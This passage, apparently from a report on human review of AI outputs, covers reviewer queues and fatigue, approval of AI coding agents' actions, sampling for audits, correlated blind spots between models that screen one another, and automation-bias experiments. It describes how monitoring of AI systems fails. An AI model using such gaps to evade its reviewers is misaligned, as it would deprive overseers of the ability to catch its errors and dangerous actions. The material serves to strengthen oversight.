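The best policy is to skip every draft whose risk is below θ/(κK) and check each of the others until its remaining risk falls to that level. The threshold rises when the queue is longer, because θ increases, and falls when the stakes are higher, because K increases.

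Bartolucci and Vivo compare two situations with the same number of arrivals. In the second, risky drafts are more common. They take longer to check, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Putting two drafts through the formula gives these review times:

| Perceived risk of the draft | Ordinary mix of drafts | Riskier mix of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 minutes | Not checked |
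| 50% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

The reviewer therefore checks each draft least when bad drafts are most common. The model produces this result without assuming that the reviewer is lazy or prone to automation bias. If a manager told the team to be more careful, the queue would grow unless the manager also added staff or reduced the number of arrivals.

Patent offices provide some evidence that less time means less scrutiny. The US patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion, and Wasserman, in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, written for the US Senate, estimates that each promotion cuts the hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications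 less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. This happened even though promoted examiners have more experience, which ought to have helped them keep up their standards. The study concerns patent applications rather than AI drafts, and a permanent cut in hours rather than a temporary queue, but the direction of the effect matches the model.

Bartolucci and Vivo assume a reviewer who weighs costs to the whole organisation, but a real reviewer may think more about targets and pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses reviewers whose pay depends on the accuracy of the final output. If the model is wrong once in ten answers, a reviewer who approves everything unread achieves 90% accuracy, and careful reading can add up to ten percentage points. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the same effort can add at most 0.1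 points. The bonus per point would have to be 100 times larger to make the effort worthwhile, and the cost grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. A bank could avoid this by rewarding reviewers for catching errors it had planted, because it decides how many to plant.

### When AI relieves an overloaded team

Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to answer a customer's question by hand and seven questions arrive each hour. That is 70 minutes of work an hour, so the backlog keeps growing. The bank then introduces a model that drafts an answer in seconds. Bartolucci and Vivo show that the drafting speed does not settle whether this helps. The model reduces the workload only if

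r + p(r)μ < τ

where μ (mu) is the average rework after an escaped error and τ (tau) is the time the task takes by hand.

If checking a draft takes four minutes and 10% of answers come back for 30 minutes of rework, each question takes an average of seven minutes. Seven questions an hour then take 49 minutes, which the employee can manage. Sending about 48% of questions through the model would be just enough to stop the backlog growing. But if 25% of answers come back, each question takes an average of 11.5 minutes and the model makes the overload worse, although it drafts as quickly as before.

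Meeting this condition may still not be enough. If each question took nine minutes with the model, the employee would save a minute on each one but still have 63 minutes of work to do every hour.

A bank can easily misjudge μ by counting only some of the rework. The complaint about BankGPT's mortgage advice took up the time of a branch loan officer, underwriters, and risk and compliance staff. If the bank counted only the hours of the team that runs the assistant, the advice would seem to have caused almost no rework. Customers also do some of the rework, and time sheets don't record their hours.

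### Reviewers who tire

The queueing model assumes that reviews do not get worse over the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It presents FALCON, a system that decides whether a person or a model should classify each image in a series. FALCON models a person's accuracy as depending on how many images they have already handled. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a short warm-up and then declines towards 70%. Because each image makes the person less reliable on later ones, FALCON may assign an easy image to the model so that the person is less tired for harder ones.

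FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue. However, Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated people whose fatigue followed the same kind of curve that FALCON was designed for. These simulated people also never recovered within a session, so a break would not have reduced their fatigue.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea to a person who approves the actions of AI coding agents, such as deleting files or releasing software. Turan wrote a set of 125 mostly difficult actions and labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should not run at all. Software gives each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run automatically.

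In the simulation, a reviewer with capacity for 25 reviews catches every dangerous action among the first 25. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
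|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With capacity for 25 reviews, escalating every action lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions through, compared with 35 at the best escalation rate. Each extra escalation gives the reviewer a chance to stop that action but makes them less likely to stop later ones. Past a certain point, the second effect outweighs the first.

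Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and states that the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike any real reviewer. If people tire more slowly, or recover after a break, the best share to escalate will be higher and might be 100%.

Reviewing 64% of answers would be a bad target for BankGPT in any case. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation are dangerous, whereas 1% of the bank's answers are wrong in the example above. Fatigue in the simulation depends on the number of reviews, not the share of answers reviewed, and 64% of 10,000 answers is 6,400 reviews a day. A reviewer who tires after 25 reviews should see a few dozen of the riskiest answers.

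The order of reviews also matters, because in Turan's model extra reviews do harm only when they come before a dangerous action. If the reviewer could review the most dangerous actions first, adding harmless ones at the end of the list would not reduce safety. Sorting is impractical when an agent is waiting to run its next command, but a hospital could easily sort a morning's batch of draft letters.

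*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that tracks whether a person's recent decisions were correct and sends them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. It does not assume that accuracy follows any particular curve, so it allows for a reviewer whose accuracy falls before lunch and recovers afterwards. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of healthy scans in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They tested their system on simulated experts, some of which followed the accuracy of real people who had labelled images.

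Mou and colleagues' system needs feedback soon after each decision on whether it was right. This is difficult for a bank, which may not know for months whether an officer was right to approve a piece of mortgage advice. The bank could check officers' decisions on planted errors the same day, but each planted error also uses a little of the attention it is meant to measure.

### Limiting what reaches reviewers

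If work keeps growing faster than the team, the organisation has to review less carefully, let the queue grow or admit less work. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues for the last of these. The starting point is that careful review is possible only while

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that arrive in a period, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available.

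Naito's case for limiting inflow depends on workload growth. Suppose a team has twice the capacity it needs and its workload grows by 30% a year. Without further hiring, it will be overloaded in 2.6 years, and doubling the staff at that point delays overload by only another 2.6 years. If the organisation slows growth to 15% instead, the original team has enough capacity for about five years. Hiring can keep up only if the staff grows at the same compound rate as the work. This is hard for a court or a patent office with a fixed budget, but easier for a bank that earns money from each additional customer, provided it can find enough qualified people.

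Naito's proposal is for institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It has three parts. A score based on features that software can count, such as pages and references, estimates how much work each submission will cause. A cap limits reviewers' weekly hours. Anyone who exceeds their allowance of submissions, or sends an unusually heavy one, must give up some of their own time. In Naito's illustration, they wait at an office that checks their identity, for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's score to the threshold. A submission at eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait.

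The cap guarantees that reviewers never work more than the set hours, even if the score is inaccurate, but the queue can still become long. If reviewers work 100 hours a week and each week's submissions need 120 hours of review, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. After a year it reaches 1,040 hours, and a new submission waits more than ten weeks.

Protecting the reviewers therefore burdens the people in the queue. Naito acknowledges that compulsory waiting would be hardest on disabled applicants, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries, while a rich company could hire others to wait. Naito would protect the legal filing date and exempt urgent proceedings, and recommends looking for a less burdensome method than the one in the illustration. Protecting the filing date would help an inventor but would do little for a patient waiting for an insurer to approve treatment.

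In the median case of Naito's simulation, the full scheme delays overload from year five to year eight. Naito assumed the ranges for growth, capacity and other inputs. The three-year gain mostly disappears if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years. Even with the full scheme, in the median case half of the demand in year ten exceeds capacity, compared with 82% if the institution relies only on stronger supervision. The more dependable part of the proposal is a limit on how much each verified person may submit. It needs no score, and it works best where the volume of submissions is growing quickly.

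Naito excludes settings such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, where the institution controls how many cases it takes. A bank has partial control over its volume. It cannot decide how many questions its customers ask, but it can decide how many customers have access to BankGPT and which questions the assistant may answer.

Organisations that run AI agents have even more control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. If the load exceeds this limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Much of the burden then falls on the organisation that chose to run the agents. This is fairer than making applicants wait, though a bank's customers will also notice if it pauses an agent that serves them.

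### Where real teams differ from the models

The numbers in these models will not apply to a real team, but several of the relationships should. Waits rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%, and uneven arrivals make this worse, so a team that plans to be busy 95% of the time can expect long queues. Any estimate of what AI saves should include rework, whatever the shape of the error curve. Turan's best escalation rates are less likely to apply, because they depend on a fatigue curve that nobody has measured for this kind of work.

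Real teams also have layers of seniority, which Bartolucci and Vivo consider one of the most important things their model leaves out. Suppose a bank has eight junior reviewers who are busy half the time and two senior specialists who are busy 95% of the time. The team's overall utilisation is 59%, which looks comfortable, but every difficult case has to wait for the two specialists. AI can create this imbalance by taking over routine drafting while sending more hard cases to senior staff.

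Demand and model quality also change. Customers who wait too long may give up, which shortens the queue, or ask the same question again through another channel, which lengthens it. A better model makes fewer errors per answer, but people may use it more. In one of Naito's examples, the error rate halves while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

The formula's most important assumption is that people work at a constant speed. According to *Modeling Load and Overwork Effects in Queueing Systems with Adaptive Service Rates*, workers in many real queues speed up when the load is high and slow down when it has been high for a long time. The formula predicts that at 12 answers an hour the loan officer's queue will grow without limit. In practice, the officer might start spending four minutes on each answer instead of five, and the queue would stop growing. The overload would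 then lead to missed errors instead of a backlog that could alert the bank. A manager can detect this by tracking the time per review and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, as well as the length of the queue.

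## Sampling and selecting outputs for human review

When people can read only some of a model's outputs, the right way to choose them depends on whether the organisation wants to know how often the model is wrong or to catch individual errors. A few hundred random checks give a bank a fair idea of BankGPT's error rate, whether the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day or a million. But those checks will catch very few of the errors, because the reading needed to catch them grows with the number of answers.

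### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose a reviewer reads n randomly chosen answers and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of wrong answers is p and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

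p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean random checks | Error rate is probably below | Reviewer hours at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1,500 |

The formula does not include the total number of answers, so finding no errors in 300 random checks supports about the same conclusion about the error rate for a million answers as for 10,000. But if 1% of a million answers are wrong, there are 10,000 errors, and reviewers will find about three of them in 300 random checks. Reviewers would have to read half of the answers to find half of the errors by random sampling, which would take 25,000 hours.

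The same arithmetic applies when a checking system has accepted no wrong answers in a test. *VeriFin* (2026) describes software that verifies models' financial claims. In one test, it accepted 35 answers from a small model and none was wrong, but the 95% interval still allowed for up to 10% of accepted answers being wrong. The software also accepted 560 answers from GPT-5.5 without an error, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5%.

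Reviewers miss some errors, which weakens the bound. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, 300 clean checks put the error rate below about 1.4% instead of 1%. Even with a perfect reviewer, a single error in 300 checks raises the bound to about 1.6%. The bound also applies only to the set of outputs the sample came from. If the bank replaces BankGPT's prompt template, a clean sample from before the change is weak evidence about answers after it.

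### Stratified sampling for rare, serious cases

Stratified sampling means dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each group separately. It is useful when the worst errors occur in a small group. If 100 of BankGPT's 10,000 daily answers go to customers who have fallen behind on their mortgage, a random sample of 300 will include only about three of those answers. The bank could instead read all 100 and a random 200 of the other 9,900.

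If reviewers find ten errors among the 100 risky answers and two among the 200 others, the error rates are 10% and 1%. To estimate the overall rate, the bank has to weight each group's rate by the group's share of all answers, which gives (1% × 10%) + (99% × 1%) = 1.09%. Dividing 12 errors by 300 checks gives 4%, which is far too high because the bank deliberately read a larger share of the risky answers.

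The bank must be able to identify a group before anyone reads the answers. A customer who never mentions the missed payments may end up among the ordinary cases, so those need checks too. If the bank splits its 300 checks evenly among 30 groups, each group gets only ten, and finding no errors in those ten doesn't rule out an error rate of about 26% in that group. A sensible bank would create separate groups only where errors are likely to be more common or more harmful. The factors in FINRA's proposal on prior approval, such as a product's complexity, are one starting point for choosing them.

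### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

To catch more errors with the same number of reviews, an organisation can score the outputs and have people read those with the worst scores. The simplest score is the model's own confidence, and a person reads every output that falls below a set threshold. This misses errors that the model makes confidently. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested several rankings on a set of deliberately altered answers. Reviewing the 20% with the lowest confidence left 79.3% of the wrong answers unread, hardly better than the 80% left by random selection.

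A confidence threshold also doesn't account for whether the reviewer will do better than the model. If the model is 70% likely to be right about a case and the available reviewer only 60%, sending the case to the reviewer makes the result worse. Learning-to-defer methods estimate both probabilities and give each case to whoever is more likely to be right. Without workload limits, they could send every case to the best reviewer, whose time is limited.

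*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for assigning cases in fraud review. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraud. Another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case. An optimiser then assigns a batch of cases at once, within each analyst's workload limit.

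Assigning the batch together, rather than one case at a time, can greatly increase the expected number of correct decisions. Suppose Ana and Ben can each review one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of getting case 1 right and a 90% chance on case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that handles the cases in order gives case 1 to Ana and leaves case 2 to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana raises this to 1.80.

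Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among nine simulated analysts and an automatic classifier. They ran six scenarios, varying the number of alerts and the penalty for rejecting an honest applicant.

In one scenario, a missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongly rejected applicant as 0.057. Weighted errors per 100 cases averaged 3.40 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 when the classifier decided every case. DeCCaF was significantly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In the remaining scenario, which had the lowest weight on false alarms and the fewest alerts, it did about as well as random assignment.

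These results are encouraging for fraud teams but provide less evidence about language models. The analysts were simulated, and each decision was a yes or no about structured data. DeCCaF also needs past cases with known correct answers, which a bank may not have for mortgage advice. It distributed only the applications that the alert model had flagged, so no analyst reviewed fraud that the model missed.

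Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than another analyst's. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which makes comparisons fair and provides new training data.

### Why the riskiest output may not be the best one to review

A reviewer can spend an hour on an answer that is almost certainly wrong and still be unable to correct it. Park and colleagues therefore rank answers by the expected benefit of a review:

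review value = r × c × h / q

Here r is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is the harm the error would do, and q is the cost of the review. Suppose one answer has a 90% risk of overstating what its source supports, and another has a 60% risk of containing a wrong number. Park and colleagues set c at 0.09 and h at 2 for overstatements, and both at 1 for wrong numbers. With equal review costs, the values are 0.16 and 0.60, so the second answer is reviewed first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

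The benchmark has 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. If people could review only 20% of the answers, they would read 144. Since 360 were wrong, at least 60% of the errors would go unread no matter how the answers were ranked.

| Ranking | Wrong answers left unread | Wrong answers left after possible repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
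| Estimated risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Ranking answers by risk and ranking them by review value both selected wrong answers almost every time. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors selected by review value, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

However, the review-value ranking never selected an overstatement, and a measure of unread errors weighted by severity rose from 0.55 to 0.67. A bank that cared most about serious harm might therefore prefer the risk ranking.

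The result also depends heavily on assumptions. Park and colleagues set c and h by hand for each type of error and used fixed rules rather than human reviewers to decide which errors counted as repairable. When they raised the two estimates behind c by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The "after possible repairs" measure also does not count the benefit of withholding an answer. In pre-release review, a loan officer who cannot correct advice can still stop it and call the customer, so reviewing an answer that cannot be corrected is more useful than the benchmark implies. The argument is stronger for after-the-fact review, where finding an error helps only if someone can act on it.

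### When a second model does the screening

A second model can screen every output and send reviewers only the ones it flags. This saves reviewers a lot of time, but if both models make the same mistake, the second model won't flag the error and no reviewer will see it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, the share that both accept is

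p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the result varies tenfold:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 |
| 0.26 | 220 |
| 0.36 | 285 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 500 |

The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open-weight models, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Mixing families still hardly reduced the shared errors, because the models' individual error rates also mattered. Shared errors fell from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9% with this method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A bank that buys its screening model from a different company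 may get little extra protection.

Adding more models does not solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's calculation, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so better models may not remove the problem.

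Testing a screen on planted errors can hide this weakness. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test has to use errors the first model makes. If a screen catches 95% of planted errors, the bank would expect it to miss five of BankGPT's 100 daily errors. But if 40 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding of the lending rules that both models share, the screen would miss those 40 and about three of the others.

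Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. The bank gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models label both claims true, they share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently label the false claim true and the true one false, so finding no errors does not show that the screen works.

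### How often screens miss errors

Language models that screen clinical notes are much better at noticing a wrong statement than a missing one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), whose company runs such screens, removed a fact from each of nearly 300 clinical notes and had models compare the notes with the consultation transcripts. The best ordinary scoring prompt flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

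Legal screens have a similar weakness. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), one model wrongly accepted 1.18% of claims that a court decision contradicted, but 9.55% of claims that the decision did not address. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents search for them. The agents were worst at finding wrong page numbers, partly because many page numbers are available only in commercial databases.

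In finance, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Detection* that the miss rate depended on the type of error. Surprisingly, the screen missed large departures from the correct answer more often than subtle ones. They then raised its overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but the improved version was also given the correct answer, which a bank would not have. *FormaFin* (2026) instead turns the clauses of financial agreements into formulas, so that software can calculate the correct answer.

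| Screen | Errors it had to find | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, improved prompt | Facts missing from clinical notes | 63.1% | 6.2% of complete notes |
| Fox and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Wrong statements in medical texts | 48.7% | 10% of correct texts |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Planted citation errors | 15.6% | 59.2% of its flags |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Planted citation errors | 37.2% | 23.9% of its flags |
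| Chen and colleagues, original screen | Errors in answers about financial filings | 5.3% to 46.8%, by type | 19.8% of all verdicts wrong, misses included |
| *FormaFin*, checking Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Wrong answers about financial agreements | 4.4% | 5.7% of correct answers |

Several of these models have stronger successors, so current miss rates may be lower. *FormaFin* did best where a formula could settle the answer, but no formula can show that a doctor's note omits something important. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds from their benchmark carried over to real notes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

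Suppose a hospital applies the improved prompt to 10,000 notes, of which 1,000 lack an important fact. At the benchmark rates, the prompt would flag 369 of these along with about 560 complete notes. Clinicians would have about 930 notes to read, and 631 faulty notes would go unread.

False alarms can use up the time that screening is meant to save. In one test in *FinVerBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial statement checks, nine of 14 model runs flagged at least 95% of the correct statements, a rate that would send reviewers nearly everything.

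Screens can also direct reviewers to a particular passage. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians read the system's ten highest-ranked possible omissions in each of 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician judged 56.4% of these to be meaningful omissions, compared with 33.2% for a more conventional screen. The higher rate makes reading more productive, but it does not show how many omissions both systems missed.

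### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of jobs and have too few reviewers to sample each job properly. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the model's capabilities, such as summarising or translating, across all the jobs that rely on them.

In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each type of document, but too rarely to reveal a pattern. When the hospital combines the reviewers' findings, it sees that the omissions happen when the input is too long. It can then shorten the input for all three tasks.

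Pooling can also give a tighter bound on the error rate. If reviewers find no errors in 100 outputs from each of the three jobs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% for each job's error rate and about 1% for the average across all three. However, the average would also be 1% if discharge instructions had a 3% error rate and the other two jobs had none, and the patients who received those instructions would bear all the risk. The hospital therefore needs to check some outputs from every job even if it pools the results.

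Kellogg and colleagues recommend screening many outputs automatically, including with other models, and having people review the flagged cases. They say people must also check the screening models periodically, and that very risky uses still need their own monitoring. Their proposal is plausible, especially for faults in the underlying model, but they support it with an imagined example and no measurements. It would help less with faults specific to one job, such as NoteAssist's connection to the booking system.

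### What to record about the selection

An auditor can estimate how many errors remain in outputs that nobody read, but only if the organisation recorded how it chose the outputs it did review. Suppose the bank randomly checks 98 of its 9,800 unescalated answers each day and finds a total of six errors over 20 days. That suggests about 30 errors a day among the unescalated answers, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 65. If the reviewers had picked the 98 answers themselves, perhaps choosing the short ones, the auditor could not make this estimate from the same six errors.

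The log of individual interventions does not contain this information, because most of it concerns outputs with no intervention. The bank would need to record:

| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every output eligible for review, including those nobody read | Check that the bank did not leave out a difficult group |
| Each output's score, group and chance of selection | Weight the results correctly and look for errors just below the threshold |
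| The selection rule, thresholds and screening model version, with dates and the names of those who changed them | See whether someone raised the threshold when the queue grew |
| The method and starting number of each random draw | Repeat the draw and get the same sample |
| Selected outputs that nobody reviewed, and why | Judge whether reviewers skipped the hardest cases |
| The screen's test results, including whose errors the test used | Estimate how many errors the screen misses |
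| The text of unread outputs, for a set period | Draw a new sample and have someone else read it |

The record of random draws matters because, without it, a manager could draw several samples and report only the best one. If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of containing no errors. A manager who draws five such samples has an 83% chance of getting at least one error-free sample to show the auditor.

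The bank can prevent this by fixing the list of outputs before the draw, then selecting outputs with a random number that someone else publishes later. It can fix the list, for example, by sending a hash of it to an outside timestamp authority. The auditor can then repeat the draw from the list and the number, and confirm that the bank reviewed the selected outputs.

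## Experiments on how well people catch model errors

Estimates of how many errors review removes depend on how often reviewers notice the error when they open a wrong answer. The bank's examples used assumed rates of 100% and 70%. In recent experiments, doctors checking AI-drafted messages and programmers checking AI-written code noticed fewer than half of the errors.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

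Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, approving one is a miss, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. Suppose a bank's reviewers read 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong. They catch 60% of the errors and also reject 5% of the correct answers.

| | Reviewers reject | Reviewers approve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong answers | 120 hits | 80 misses |
| 9,800 correct answers | 490 false alarms | 9,310 correct approvals |

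The 80 missed errors reach customers. Review has cut the error rate in the answers sent out from 2% to about 0.85%, but four out of five rejected answers were fine. A manager who looked only at the rejections might tell the reviewers to be less strict, which would let more errors through.

The overall share of correct decisions is a poor measure of reviewers. These reviewers are right 94.3% of the time, but someone who approved every answer without reading it would be right 98% of the time. The hit rate can also mislead when it is reported without false alarms. A reviewer who rejected 60% of the 10,000 answers at random would also catch about 60% of the errors, but would raise about 5,880 false alarms.

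### Doctors reviewing a language model's work

Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors review 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, so only about 25% to 35% succeeded. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

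The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing anything. A larger share of doctors failed to fix the errors, so some must have edited a draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as successful reviews would overestimate the share of errors its doctors catch. The simulation does not show how many mistakes the doctors would have made if they had written the replies themselves.

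Training in AI use does not reliably prevent such misses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

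Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given recommendations with the planted errors. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, so they understate how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy in the cases where it appeared. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the other three. Participants were free to ignore the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% used them.

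Every doctor in the trial had ChatGPT available, so the result does not show whether those with faulty advice would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and wrong support made them less accurate than they were at baseline.

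*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used actual model errors. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the rest received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. When the advice was little more than a diagnosis, GPT-4 was right in 75% of cases. Radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 25% to 31% of the cases where it was wrong, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. They gave a different diagnosis in 10% to 19% of the cases where it was right.

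Some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided, so not all of those shared wrong diagnoses are evidence of automation bias. Radiologists also rejected correct advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so on these cases a hospital would have gained more from fewer mistaken overrides than from stricter reviewers.

### Why extra checking may not find the error

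In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed what people do between receiving faulty work and accepting it. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each, and an AI agent wrote the code. For two tasks the code was correct, for two it failed an automatic check, and for two it passed the check but had a hidden fault. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

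Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults for which there was a result. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory check, so they were not simply careless. In 35 cases their checking produced evidence that exposed the fault. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of these and fixed the fault in 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways.

One task shows why so much checking found nothing. The code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance would not have been zero. Similarly, a loan officer could recheck all the arithmetic in BankGPT's affordability estimate without noticing that it left out the customer's other debts.

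Participants' confidence ratings did not reveal when they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared across the same person's tasks. Among the 16 people who caught one hidden fault and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the task where they caught it.

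Typing speed and cursor movement in the activity logs also did not distinguish successful reviews from failed ones. Participants who caught a fault spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. An organisation that treats clicks and keystrokes as signs of careful review could therefore reward reviewers who miss faults.

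Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a similar pattern in an older kind of experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

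### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

A discriminatory recommendation is harder to catch than a coding fault because it may look reasonable in any single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

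The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked had done well. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third got advice from a "generic" program that used gender and nationality among its inputs, and the rest got advice from a "fair" program that did not. Both programs were conventional statistical models, not language models. The generic one strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers told the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

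The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair program favoured neither sex, and those who used the generic program favoured men. The generic program also pushed choices against Italian applicants, while the fair program did not remove the existing nationality bias. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a trade press article in HRD, describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's hiring choices also reflected the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

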